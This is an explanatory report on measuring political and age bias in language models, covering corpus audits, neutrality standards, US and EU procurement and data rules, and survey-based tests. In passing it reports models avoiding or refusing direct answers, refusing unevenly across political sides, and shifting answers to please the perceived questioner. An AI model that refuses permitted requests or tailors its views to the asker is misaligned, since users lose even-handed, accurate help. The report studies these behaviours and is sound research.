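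One of the issues, "liberal society", covers civil rights, protection of minorities, gender equality and gay and transgender rights. In Dolma, 44 percent of the political documents supported it and 6 percent opposed it, so the score is (44 − 6) ÷ (44 + 6), or 0.76. In the supervised fine-tuning data, 62 percent supported it and 1 percent opposed it, which gives a score of 0.97. Dolma scores −0.4 on stricter limits to migration, but that score is based on far fewer documents, since 90 percent took no position.

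The results on economic policy are a reason to check each issue by hand. The classifier labelled 5 percent of Dolma's political documents as supporting free markets and deregulation and 13 percent as opposing them, a score of −0.44. But when people labelled 200 Dolma documents to test the classifier, they marked 44 as in favour and 14 as against. The test documents may not be a random sample, so the two results do not necessarily contradict each other, but they leave it unclear whether Dolma leans left on economics.

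*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026), a separate audit, adds to that doubt. It covers 15 sensitive topics in C4, a cleaned web crawl that Google used for T5 and other models. A language model labeled each text in the role of several personas, which makes the result less dependent on one point of view. The analysis also included equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is smaller than a margin set in advance. An ordinary test may find no difference only because it had too little data. C4 leaned clearly left on gender equality, gay and transgender rights and abortion, but was fairly balanced on economic topics. The two audits agree on social questions, but a developer should be more cautious about claiming an economic lean.

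### Comparing the corpus with the model

The auditors gave the models statements about the eight issues in several wordings, including negated and opposite versions, and scored the answers the same way they had scored the documents. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores. The correlation is 1 if the model's scores rise and fall exactly in line with the corpus's from issue to issue, and 0 if there is no linear relation. It averaged 0.87 across seven model-dataset pairs.

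The correlation is high, but it is based on only eight issues. For a single pair of model and corpus with a correlation of 0.88, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. Five of the seven pairs also come from stages of one model, OLMo 2. The weakest correlation, 0.63, was between Pythia, an older model, and its training corpus, and it was not statistically significant. Pythia is a base model and often failed to give a usable answer.

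A correlation also ignores the size of the scores. If a corpus scores 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1 on three issues and a model scores 0.5, 1 and −0.5, the correlation is 1, although the model's opinions are five times as strong. The average correlation of 0.87 is therefore not evidence that the models' opinions are only as strong as those in their data.

The result also cannot show which corpus a model learned from, because the pretraining corpora resemble each other too closely. RefinedWeb and Dolma correlate at 0.99 across the eight issues. OLMo 2's base model correlates with Dolma at 0.88, so its correlation with RefinedWeb must be at least about 0.8, even though RefinedWeb is not in its training data.

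### Supreme Court cases

In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) used narrower questions and added a comparison with the public. They started from a survey about 32 United States Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. For each case, between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans had said whether they agreed with the court's decision.

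The researchers searched five public corpora for documents about each case, using the topic and the names of the two parties as search terms. For *Baze v. Rees*, on execution by lethal injection, they searched for "lethal injection", "capital punishment", "Baze" and "Rees", which returned 206 documents from Dolma. Llama 3-70B then scored each document from 1 (strongly against the decision) to 5 (strongly for it) or marked it as unrelated, and the researchers took the average score as the corpus's position on the case. Searching by keyword finds far more relevant text per document read than random sampling would, but it misses documents that discuss executions in other words. The researchers also left out documents longer than about 4,000 words.

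They checked the model's scores against human scores on a small sample of either 80 or 60 documents (the paper gives both figures). The rank correlation was 0.68, not far below the 0.76 between two people who scored the same 20 documents.

Xu and colleagues asked eight models about each case 30 times, using six versions of the prompt. Only two of the models, both versions of the first OLMo, were definitely trained on one of the corpora in the form the researchers searched. Their answers correlated with Dolma's positions at 0.57 and 0.63. Squaring these correlations suggests that Dolma's positions account for about a third to two fifths of the variation in the two models' answers.

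Most of the models showed no significant correlation with the surveyed public, with Democrats or with Republicans. But even when a model correlates significantly with the corpus and not with the public, the difference between the two correlations may not be significant. Xu and colleagues tested this difference with the Williams test, which accounts for the linked errors that arise because both correlations use the same model's answers. The two OLMo models and GPT-4o were significantly closer to Dolma than to any of the human groups. Llama 3-70B correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, a public corpus similar to its training data, and at 0.48 with Democrats, a difference that could be due to chance. T0, an older model, correlated significantly only with the public as a whole, and the multilingual BLOOMZ did not match the English corpora.

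With 32 cases, the confidence interval around 0.63 runs from about 0.36 to 0.80, which is narrower than eight issues would give. But the cases are prominent American disputes, not a random sample of political questions, so they are weak evidence of how a model would discuss Indian farm subsidies, for example. Neither the cases nor the eight issues measure how a corpus describes old people, so a developer concerned about ageism would need a new audit with its own labels.

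### Matching copied text

An auditor who suspects a particular source can search for copies of its text, which avoids asking a classifier for political judgments. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared articles that the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated with the Chinese part of CulturaX, a multilingual web corpus, by looking for overlapping sequences of five words. About 3.1 million CulturaX documents matched, or 1.64 percent, which is about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 percent.

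Dolma, where 94 percent of documents are neutral, probably has the same gap between the whole corpus and a single subject. When a user asks about abortion, the balance of documents on abortion is likely to matter more than the balance of the whole corpus. Text matching finds only material that someone thought to look for, and it would not detect a million people independently expressing the same view on a forum.

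### Why a correlation leaves the cause open

The simplest explanation is that the models may have learned their stances from the corpora. In the OLMo audit, base models already leaned in the same direction as the finished assistants, though the signal was weak. But GPT-4o's stances also correlated with those in Dolma, and OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's training data. The corpora are so alike that a model could match one of them because it learned from a different source with similar opinions.

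Part of the correlation may also come from using a language model to classify what the documents supported, as both studies did. In Xu and colleagues' study, Llama 3-70B classified the documents and was also one of the eight models tested. If Llama tends to classify ambiguous text as supporting the positions it takes in its own answers, and other models take the same positions, the corpus will appear to agree with all of them. The human checks limit how large this effect can be, but a rank correlation of 0.68 does not rule it out.

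Post-training is another possible cause, and the two studies differ on it. The OLMo auditors found a correlation of 0.93 between the supervised fine-tuning data and the model trained on it. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation with post-training data. However, they could easily have missed a correlation, because only 15 of their 32 cases had any relevant documents in the fine-tuning set and only 10 had any in the preference data.

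Post-training can affect a model's attitudes to countries more than the corpus does. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared base models from seven developers with the chat versions built on them. For six of the seven, post-training moved the answers in favour of the developer's own country or region. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was neutral about China, while the chat version's odds of favouring it were about 18 times as high. A researcher who tested only the chat version and then found pro-Chinese text in the pretraining corpus would have wrongly attributed the bias to pretraining. To separate the effects of the corpus and post-training, researchers have to change the training data and keep everything else the same.

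## Choosing the standard a model is judged against

Before testing a model for bias, a tester has to decide what an unbiased answer would look like, because the same answer can pass under one standard and fail under another. This is true whether or not evidence has settled the question. People disagree about whether Congress should raise the age at which Americans can claim a full Social Security pension, partly because they value different things. Evidence has settled that human activity is the main cause of recent climate change, though many people don't accept it.

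### Matching a population

A tester could require the model's answers to match the opinions of a group of people. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call this distributional pluralism. A model that meets this standard is as likely to give each response to a prompt as the reference population is. If, hypothetically, 30 percent of Americans wanted a higher pension age, a model asked whether to raise it would say yes in about 30 of every 100 runs. With this standard, nobody has to judge which opinions are good. It also suits researchers who want to test survey questions on a model before asking people.

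Sorensen and colleagues recommend comparing whole distributions of answers, because averages hide disagreement. On a scale from 1 to 5, a group split evenly between 1 and 5 has the same average as a group in which everyone answers 3. Survey-based scores compare whole distributions in this way.

The main difficulty in matching a model's answers to public opinion is choosing the population. A chatbot with users in many countries could match American adults, its own users, or people in the user's country, and these groups may disagree about pensions. A matched model would also express a prejudice as often as people in the chosen population hold it. It would have to repeat their factual errors too, so if 40 percent of them thought climate change was mainly natural, it would have to say so in 40 percent of runs.

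### Treating each side equally

Equal treatment needs no survey. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, describe a version called uniform neutrality, which they write as

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

A model can be judged by whether its responses to a question stay comparable when details about the user or the subject change. A person asking where to register to vote should get an equally helpful answer in a liberal or a conservative state, and a question about Trump should get an answer similar in tone to the same question about Obama. A tester can also ask the model for the best case for raising the pension age and the best case against it, then compare the quality and caveats of the two answers. Some developers use pairs like this in their own tests of even-handedness.

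The tester still has to decide which sides count. Sorensen and colleagues propose Overton pluralism, named after the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". For the pension question, the reasonable answers might include raising the age only for people in desk jobs, which a two-sided test would miss.

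The second half of the definition causes trouble with climate change, because many people believe the causes are natural. Sorensen and colleagues avoid this by separating out correct answers, which are either conclusively verified or accepted by an overwhelming majority. The claim that humans cause climate change qualifies on the evidence alone. The tester must therefore classify a question as factual or contested before applying the standard, and that classification largely determines the verdict. Misclassifying the question leads to "both-sidesism", in which a model treats a weak claim as equal to a strong one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that models could state how much support each view has, though they note that models at the time did this badly.

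### Accuracy, whichever side it favours

A tester who cares only about truth will not fault a model whose correct answers please Democrats more often than Republicans, or the reverse. Fisher and colleagues argue that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so a developer who insists on balance may have to include worse information.

But accuracy settles only part of most political questions. Evidence can show how much money a higher pension age would save and which workers would lose most, but not whether the saving is worth the loss. A model could urge every user to oppose the change and still meet a standard of accuracy, as long as its figures were right. True statements can also mislead when others are left out, as in the article on rent control that lists only the harms. When experts disagree, someone has to decide what counts as accurate, and a government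 or company with that power could use it to favour its own side.

### Declining to take sides

A developer can also train a model not to give a verdict. Fisher and colleagues distinguish refusal, where the model does not respond to the question, from avoidance, where it gives related information without answering. For example, an avoidant model asked what share of the budget should go to schools might give the ages of the pupils. Users can easily recognise refusal, and it stops a widely used chatbot from nudging them all towards the same view.

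However, a model can refuse unevenly. Suppose it declines 30 percent of requests to argue for less immigration and 5 percent of requests to argue for more. Each refusal looks neutral, but the overall pattern favours one side, so a tester has to compare refusal rates across matched requests. Refusing to give facts also has drawbacks. Fisher and colleagues mention a minority group that cannot find out its rights. A model that declines the climate question withholds an answer that scientists have established.

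The table gives each standard's verdict on a model that always answers in the same way.

| Answer | Matching the public | Equal treatment | Accuracy | Declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pension age: "no", with correct figures | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Pension age: the case for and against | Cannot score it | Passes | Passes if the facts are right | Passes |
| Climate: "yes, mainly human activity" | Fails if the public is divided | Passes unless doubters count as a side | Passes | Fails |
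| Climate: equal cases for human and natural causes | Cannot score it | Passes only if doubters count as a side | Fails | Passes |

No single standard works well for both questions. Accuracy works best for the climate question but permits one-sided advice on pensions. A tester would do better to use accuracy for settled facts and equal treatment for contested values, and to check that refusals are even. People will still argue about which questions are matters of settled fact and which are matters of contested values.

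### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues argue that no model can be fully neutral. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares. Moderate views are also a political position, and staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger. No one can fully verify neutrality either, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hidden. Technical obstacles include skewed training data and the randomness of the output, which can make single answers biased even if the average is neutral.

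Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, "Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible" treats neutrality as a matter of degree and proposes eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to a single answer: refusal, avoidance, presenting all reasonable views, and labelling the answer's bias. Three apply to a whole system: treating all users alike, mirroring each user's own views, and publishing the system's known biases. The last is a market of many systems with different biases. Some of these conflict, since a model that mirrors its users cannot also give them all the same answer. Mirroring may also reinforce what users already believe.

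The argument against perfect neutrality is convincing, but if there is no neutral point, testers cannot measure how far a model is from it. They can measure narrower gaps that have a defined zero, such as the difference between refusal rates on matched requests. A model with no gap in refusal rates may still be biased in other ways.

Fisher and colleagues' experiment shows how much the choice of standard affects the score. They decided how a model should respond to each type of question, then tested several models. They wanted direct answers to 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead gave several viewpoints 68.8 percent of the time and avoided the question 16.7 percent of the time, which they counted as excessive caution. A tester who wanted every view represented would have approved of most of those answers. The figures are a poor guide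 to current chatbots because the models are now old and GPT-4o, one of the models tested, also labelled the responses.

Sorensen and colleagues describe another goal, steerable pluralism, in which a model faithfully adopts a perspective on request. A socialist and a libertarian could each ask for help with a speech on pensions and get one that reflects their own views. The developer must decide which perspectives to allow, and crude instructions such as "answer like an old person" can produce stereotypes. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also counts personalisation to a single user as steerable pluralism. A model can be steerable and still lean strongly when nobody specifies a perspective, so testers need to check its default answers separately.

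### US procurement rules

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025. It requires US federal agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. "Truth-seeking" is an accuracy standard that requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" is closer to equal treatment. It requires models to be nonpartisan and forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the neutrality principle partly through disclosure, for example by publishing the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model.

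Because this ban includes the word "intentionally", a developer whose model picks up a political lean from web text has not obviously broken it, although the general requirement of neutrality might still apply. The order's examples are also uneven, since the only "dogma" it names is diversity, equity and inclusion. Under that heading it lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Whether and how much these concepts affect people is partly a question of evidence, so the truth-seeking principle could require a model to discuss findings that an official considers ideological.

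The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) put the order into practice that December. It restates both principles without mentioning diversity, equity and inclusion. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the memo expires after two years unless the office extends it. Agencies must ask vendors for basic documents and a way for users to report violations. They may also ask for the results of bias tests. The memo's example tests for equal treatment with paired prompts on political topics. The memo does not require an audit of the training corpus.

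By late 2026, agencies used different wording. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, dropped the ban on partisan judgments from its standard contract clause. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect on October 19. The next day, the Pentagon issued contract templates based on both original principles. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the Pentagon's memo describes compliance with the White House directives as mandatory.

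Supporters believe the order corrects bias that developers introduced deliberately. The order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images, and Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, predicted that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that language models give probabilistic answers and cannot be perfectly accurate, according to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026).

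The revised clause only partly satisfied some critics. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but objects that "ideological content" could mean different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, considers the new version much less harmful but warns that an administration could interpret even the accuracy requirement to suit its politics.

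### European and Californian rules

The EU's AI Act treats bias mainly as harm to people. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to examine their data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or cause unlawful discrimination. They must also take steps to correct those biases. The data must be sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This is a population standard, but it applies to the make-up of the data, not to the opinions in it. A hiring system that marked down older applicants could breach these rules, but a chatbot that leaned left on taxation probably would not.

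The Article 10 duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed them. They start in December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and in August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026). The Omnibus also added Article 4a, which lets developers process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias under strict conditions. Developers must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Sensitive data includes political opinions, so Article 4a matters to anyone who wants to estimate the politics of the people who wrote a corpus.

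Some critics think the Act is too strict, and others worry about its exceptions. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes were mostly cosmetic. Before the changes passed, the EU's data protection bodies recommended that the use of sensitive data be strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to the National Law Review.

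Under a separate duty, developers of general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots, have had to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, similarly requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their datasets, including the sources and the period of collection. The collection dates are useful because the partisan balance of posts on Twitter reversed between 2020 and 2024. Neither law sets a standard of political neutrality for the data. Outsiders can use the summaries to make their own judgments, but a list of sources does not show who wrote the text or which opinions it contains.

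Fisher and colleagues cite California's law as an example of how governments can promote transparency, but warn that badly designed rules could infringe companies' free speech rights. Besides a list of data sources, they would like a "political nutrition label" that breaks down a model's leanings by type, such as economic and social, with separate versions for different countries. They leave open who should decide what goes on the label.

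## Testing whose opinions a model's answers match

Testers can use existing opinion polls to check whose opinions a model's answers match. Pollsters have asked thousands of people carefully worded questions and recorded each person's age, income, education, religion and party. A tester asks the model the same questions and compares the distribution of its answers with each group's.

The tester can measure the spread of a model's answers by asking the same question many times and counting each answer. If the developer gives access to the model's token probabilities, the tester can instead label the options A to D, run the question once, and read the probability of each letter as the next token.

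### The representativeness score

The usual comparison relies on the Wasserstein distance, W, which is the least amount of shifting that turns one spread of answers into another. Shifting 10 percent of the answers by one option adds 0.1 to the distance, and shifting them by three options adds 0.3. If people answer "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is therefore closer to them than one that answers "not at all". With N options the distance cannot exceed N − 1, so the score for one question is

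representativeness = 1 − W ÷ (N − 1)

A score of 1 is a perfect match, and a score of 0 means the model and the group put all their answers at opposite ends of the scale.

Here is an invented question with four options. The last column adds up the answers from A onward.

| | A | B | C | D | Running totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 60, 90, 100 |
| People under 30 | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 50, 80, 95 |
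| People over 65 | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20, 50, 80 |

W is the sum of the gaps between two rows of running totals:

- under 30: W = 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.25, so the score is 1 − 0.25 ÷ 3 = 0.92
- over 65: W = 0.40 + 0.40 + 0.20 = 1.00, so the score is 1 − 1.00 ÷ 3 = 0.67

A group's overall score is its average over all the questions. No model can score 1 for every group, because the groups disagree with each other.

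### Sixty groups of Americans

The score comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), which most later work builds on. They used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls, on subjects from guns to automation, to compare nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 groups of Americans. They inferred the models' opinions from the probabilities the models assigned to the option letters, and analysed refusals separately.

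None of the models matched the public well. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the general population than any model was. Most of the models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

The base models gave similar answers, which were closest to those of people with low incomes, people with moderate politics, and Protestants or Catholics. The answers of OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closer to those of people who were liberal, well paid, well educated and not religious. This is consistent with OpenAI's report that the workers it hired to judge answers were mostly young and college-educated. The table compares a base model, davinci, with text-davinci-003, the most recent of the feedback-trained models.

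| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 0.795 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65+ | 0.770 | 0.698 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate | 0.775 | 0.716 |
| Protestant | 0.787 | 0.694 |
| Agnostic | 0.767 | 0.716 |
| Republican | 0.769 | 0.679 |
| Democrat | 0.781 | 0.718 |

The order of the income, education and religious groups reverses between the two columns, and the gap between the parties triples. But text-davinci-003 matches every group worse than davinci does, including the groups it is supposed to favour. OpenAI built text-davinci-003 from a different base model, so the differences between the columns cannot be attributed to feedback training alone. AI21's feedback-trained model behaved much like its base models, so feedback training does not always shift opinions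 in the same way.

Santurkar and colleagues name people over 65, widowed people, Mormons and frequent churchgoers among the groups that all the models represented poorly. The age finding holds mainly for the base models and AI21's tuned model, whose scores fell steadily from the youngest group to the oldest. Davinci's gap of 0.025 between those two groups is equivalent to moving an extra 7.5 percent of the answers by one option on a four-option question. Text-davinci-003 had almost no gap, and its score was slightly lower for people aged 50 to 64 than for people over 65.

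The researchers also asked the models to imitate each of 22 groups, none defined by age, when answering 500 contentious questions. Most models then matched the groups' opinions a little better, but usually by a similar amount for every group, so the gaps between groups remained. The models' leanings also varied by topic. For example, text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals overall but to conservatives on religion.

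### Age and values

Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024), in *The Generation Gap*, looked at age specifically and went beyond the United States. They put 249 questions from the World Values Survey to six models, including ChatGPT, using eight versions of each prompt. The questions fall into 13 categories, such as religion, security and trust. For each category, the researchers condensed the average answers of each age group and of the model into three numbers and measured the distance between them. They then ranked six age groups from nearest to farthest and fitted a straight line to the ranks:

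rank of age group i ≈ β + α × i

Here i is the age group, from 1 (ages 18 to 24) to 6 (over 65). A positive α means the model's answers are closer to those of younger people.

When compared with Americans, the models' answers generally matched younger people's views more closely, except on happiness and well-being. They also leaned young in most categories when compared with people in China, but much less so for Ethiopia and Nigeria. Telling ChatGPT to answer as an American of a given age brought no improvement in eight of the 13 categories.

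The lean is not consistent across models and categories. Only 46 of the 78 combinations of model and category had a statistically significant trend in either direction, even with a lenient threshold of 10 percent. Security and ethical values were the only categories with a significant trend in all six models. Because α is based on ranks, it also doesn't measure the size of a difference. If the distances rise steadily with age, α is 1 whether the oldest group is 5 percent farther from the model than the youngest or five times as far. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only a direction, so a developer cannot use their results to judge whether the lean is large enough to matter.

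### Newer models

Tests from 2025 and 2026 do not show a general tilt toward younger people. Some models still have one, and others do not.

The broadest test is *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), which put questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, 20 times each. It then compared each model's most common answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. On average, the models' answers matched those of both the youngest and the oldest generations less well than those of the population as a whole. But the pattern varied between models, so the match with old people's answers depends mainly on the model.

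Scores differed more clearly by education, finances, religion and country. The models matched people better the more educated and financially comfortable those people were. The difference was 0.039 between people who felt they managed best on their income and those who felt they managed worst. Protestants scored about 0.05 higher than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. The largest difference, 0.09, was between Sweden and Bulgaria. These scores compare individuals with a single answer from the model, so they are not on the same scale as those of Santurkar and colleagues.

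A slightly older set of models did match younger people's opinions more closely, on average. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) scores five models out of 100 on how closely they matched each age group's survey answers. The average was 85.1 for people aged 18 to 29 and 82.7 for people over 65. More than half of that difference came from one small model, OLMo 2 7B, which scored 68.9 for the younger group and 62.1 for the older one. The gap for Claude 3.5 was only 0.4.

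Training stage also affects whose answers a model matches, but not in a consistent direction. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 open-weight models rate how polite, intimate or offensive a text was, and compared the ratings with those of people aged 18 to 69. Base models were generally closest to the oldest raters, while most of the models tuned to follow instructions were closest to the youngest. The base models in the 2023 study had leaned toward younger people instead. Both results can be right, because rating a rude comment is a different task from giving an opinion on guns, and the age pattern varied even between the three rating tasks. Neither result supports a general rule that pretraining makes a model's answers resemble those of young people.

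Adding an age to the prompt is a poor remedy. In Occhipinti and colleagues' tests, it made no clear difference to how well the tuned models matched any age group. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) tried the same approach and compared the answers with survey data from France, Italy, Poland and Sweden, in which adults under 35 were lonelier than adults over 65, contrary to the stereotype. When models were told to answer as a member of each age group, only DeepSeek reproduced that order in all four countries.

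### Stereotypes about age

A model could match pensioners' opinions perfectly and still make false assumptions about old people, so testing for those assumptions requires different methods. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) studied whether online media and language models portray women as younger than men. US census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women.

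The researchers began with 3,495 words for kinds of people, such as "intern" and "military personnel". A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts have similar lists. The researchers used sets of matched sentences to define one scale from female to male and another from young to old, then placed every word on both. In GPT-2 Large, the two positions correlated at 0.87, so roles with more male associations also tended to have older ones. Eight other models showed the same pattern, as did more than a million images from sites such as Google, Wikipedia and IMDb.

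The researchers then had ChatGPT write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations under male and female names. On average, the women were 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 years less experience. When ChatGPT scored the résumés, it rated older applicants higher, and age raised men's scores more than women's. A 1.6-year difference would be hard to notice in a single résumé, but an employer who used the model to rank thousands of applicants could disadvantage older women.

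*BiasLab* (2026) also found a preference for older workers in nine of ten models, though it was mostly small. It used pairs of opposite statements. All ten models strongly rejected the claim that organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers, but they agreed much less strongly with the reverse, so testing only the first statement would have overestimated the bias. Researchers also need to define "age bias" before measuring it, because the same model could share young people's opinions and prefer older job applicants.

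### Faults of survey questions as a test

The representativeness score depends on how varied a model's answers are, as well as on which opinions they express. A model that guessed at random, giving each of the four options in the earlier example a probability of 25 percent, would score 0.97 for people over 65 and 0.75 for people under 30. A model that always chose A, the most common answer among young people, would also score 0.75 for the young, so the score cannot distinguish guessing from exaggerating the majority view.

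This is a practical problem because post-training makes answers much less varied. Occhipinti and colleagues measured variety on a scale from 0, when one option has all the probability, to 1, when all options are equally likely. Base models averaged 0.919 and tuned models 0.274. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option and approved of Joe Biden 99 percent of the time, a rate no large group of people reaches. Its low scores therefore partly reflect certainty rather than unusual opinions. More evenly spread answers may have helped ada, the smallest base model in the 2023 study, which scored highest of all nine models for every age group. If young Americans' answers are also more evenly spread than old people's, this could partly explain why base models match the young better.

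A tester can guard against this by also checking how often the model's most likely answer is the group's most common one. Occhipinti and colleagues did so, and their main comparisons held up. Wightman and colleagues used a single answer per question, which avoids the problem of spread but favors models that stay near the middle of the scale, because a middle answer is never very far from anyone's. Claude Opus 4.7 often chose the midpoint and had the highest overall score of the ten models. The researchers concluded that its midpoint answers did not explain their main findings, but these answers may have affected some group differences for that model.

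The order of the options also affects the answers. When Santurkar and colleagues shuffled them, text-davinci-002's score for people in the Northeast fell from 0.764 to 0.713, a larger difference than any between age groups in their study. The ranking of groups stayed largely the same, so option order casts more doubt on claims about how representative a model is than on claims about which groups its answers match best. Wording has similar effects. Liu and colleagues got inconsistent answers to 56.3 percent of their questions across the eight versions of the prompt, and averaged the answers.

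Forcing a model to choose an answer can produce opinions that users would rarely see. Developers train many models to avoid taking sides on contested subjects, yet the feedback-trained models in the 2023 study rarely refused when they had to pick a letter. Allowing refusals makes models harder to compare, because some leave more questions unanswered than others. Claude Opus 4.7 gave no usable answer in about 21 percent of Wightman and colleagues' runs, while DeepSeek V4 did so in about 1 percent. To compare the models fairly, the researchers dropped eight questions that at least one model never answered. Most of these concerned controversial topics or particular institutions, so the comparison lost some of the questions on which groups are most likely to disagree.

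The probability of a letter may also differ from what the model writes when it can answer freely. Wightman and colleagues let the models reply in their own words and used a program to convert the replies to the survey's scale. The program was right for 97.6 percent of the 127 replies they checked by hand. This method removes one source of error, but a model may show its political slant differently when a user asks for advice on how to vote than when it answers a survey question.

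*Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025) looked for a default age in models' free-text answers. In four of five models, answers written without a persona were closest in meaning to those written as a middle-aged person, and in four of five they were farthest from those written as an old person. However, this comparison relies on the models' own imitations of old people. If a model's imitation were a crude stereotype, its ordinary answers would be far from that imitation even if they suited real old people well.

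A model's answers can also depend on who it takes the questioner to be. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models on 30 strongly partisan Pew questions. Introducing the questioner as a student or a retiree changed the answers little, while a partisan cue changed them about 13 times as much as the largest of these shifts. When the prompt gave no clue about the questioner, the models were asked which answer that person would prefer, and they chose one typical of Democrats 75 percent of the time. Part of the political lean that a survey test measures may therefore come from the model's guess about who is asking.

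### Social media as a possible cause

None of these studies ties the age tilt specifically to social media text. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that base models resemble one another because developers trained them on similar snapshots of the internet, but they did not examine that text. Liu and colleagues did not test where the lean came from.

Guilbeault and colleagues come closest, since they describe GPT-2's training data as mainly Reddit data and the pages it links to. However, WebText, the dataset used to train GPT-2, holds only the linked pages. The same stereotype appeared in models trained on other sources, including news and Wikipedia, which suggests a cause broader than one platform. The researchers propose that training data with equal numbers of male and female contributors might reduce the bias, but they did not test this, and they leave the cause to future work.

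The survey in Wightman and colleagues' data also asked people how much time they spent online, which allows a rough check. If heavy internet users wrote most of the training text, models should match them best. The models matched the heaviest users better than average, but also people who spent little or no time online. The researchers have no explanation for the match with this second group, which would not be expected if models simply absorbed the views of whoever posts most.

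## Testing for political lean in ordinary answers

Many testers have replaced multiple-choice questionnaires with requests that resemble ordinary use, such as explaining tariffs or drafting a speech, because few people give a chatbot a survey. Any political lean in the answers shows in which arguments they include and how much space each one gets.

### The trouble with political quizzes

Much early work on the politics of chatbots relied on the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The quiz has no neutral option. It converts the answers into a position on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

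Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. In ten of them, the researchers had told the model to pick one of the options. Röttger and colleagues tested ten models without that instruction. Four never gave a valid answer, and even the model that gave the most valid answers failed to give one for about a quarter of the statements. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 63 argued both sides and only 6 were refusals, so forcing a choice had often turned a balanced answer into a one-sided one.

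Small changes in wording also changed the results. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each statement, its position shifted from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), where negative numbers mean left and libertarian. This shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the quiz's own 2020 chart.

The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model for blog posts and opinion pieces about the same statements. GPT-3.5's usual answer changed from agreement to disagreement on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral's on 23. Neither model changed from disagreement to agreement on any statement, so their quiz answers may partly reflect a habit of agreeing with multiple-choice statements. On economic questions, about two thirds of the changes went from left to right.

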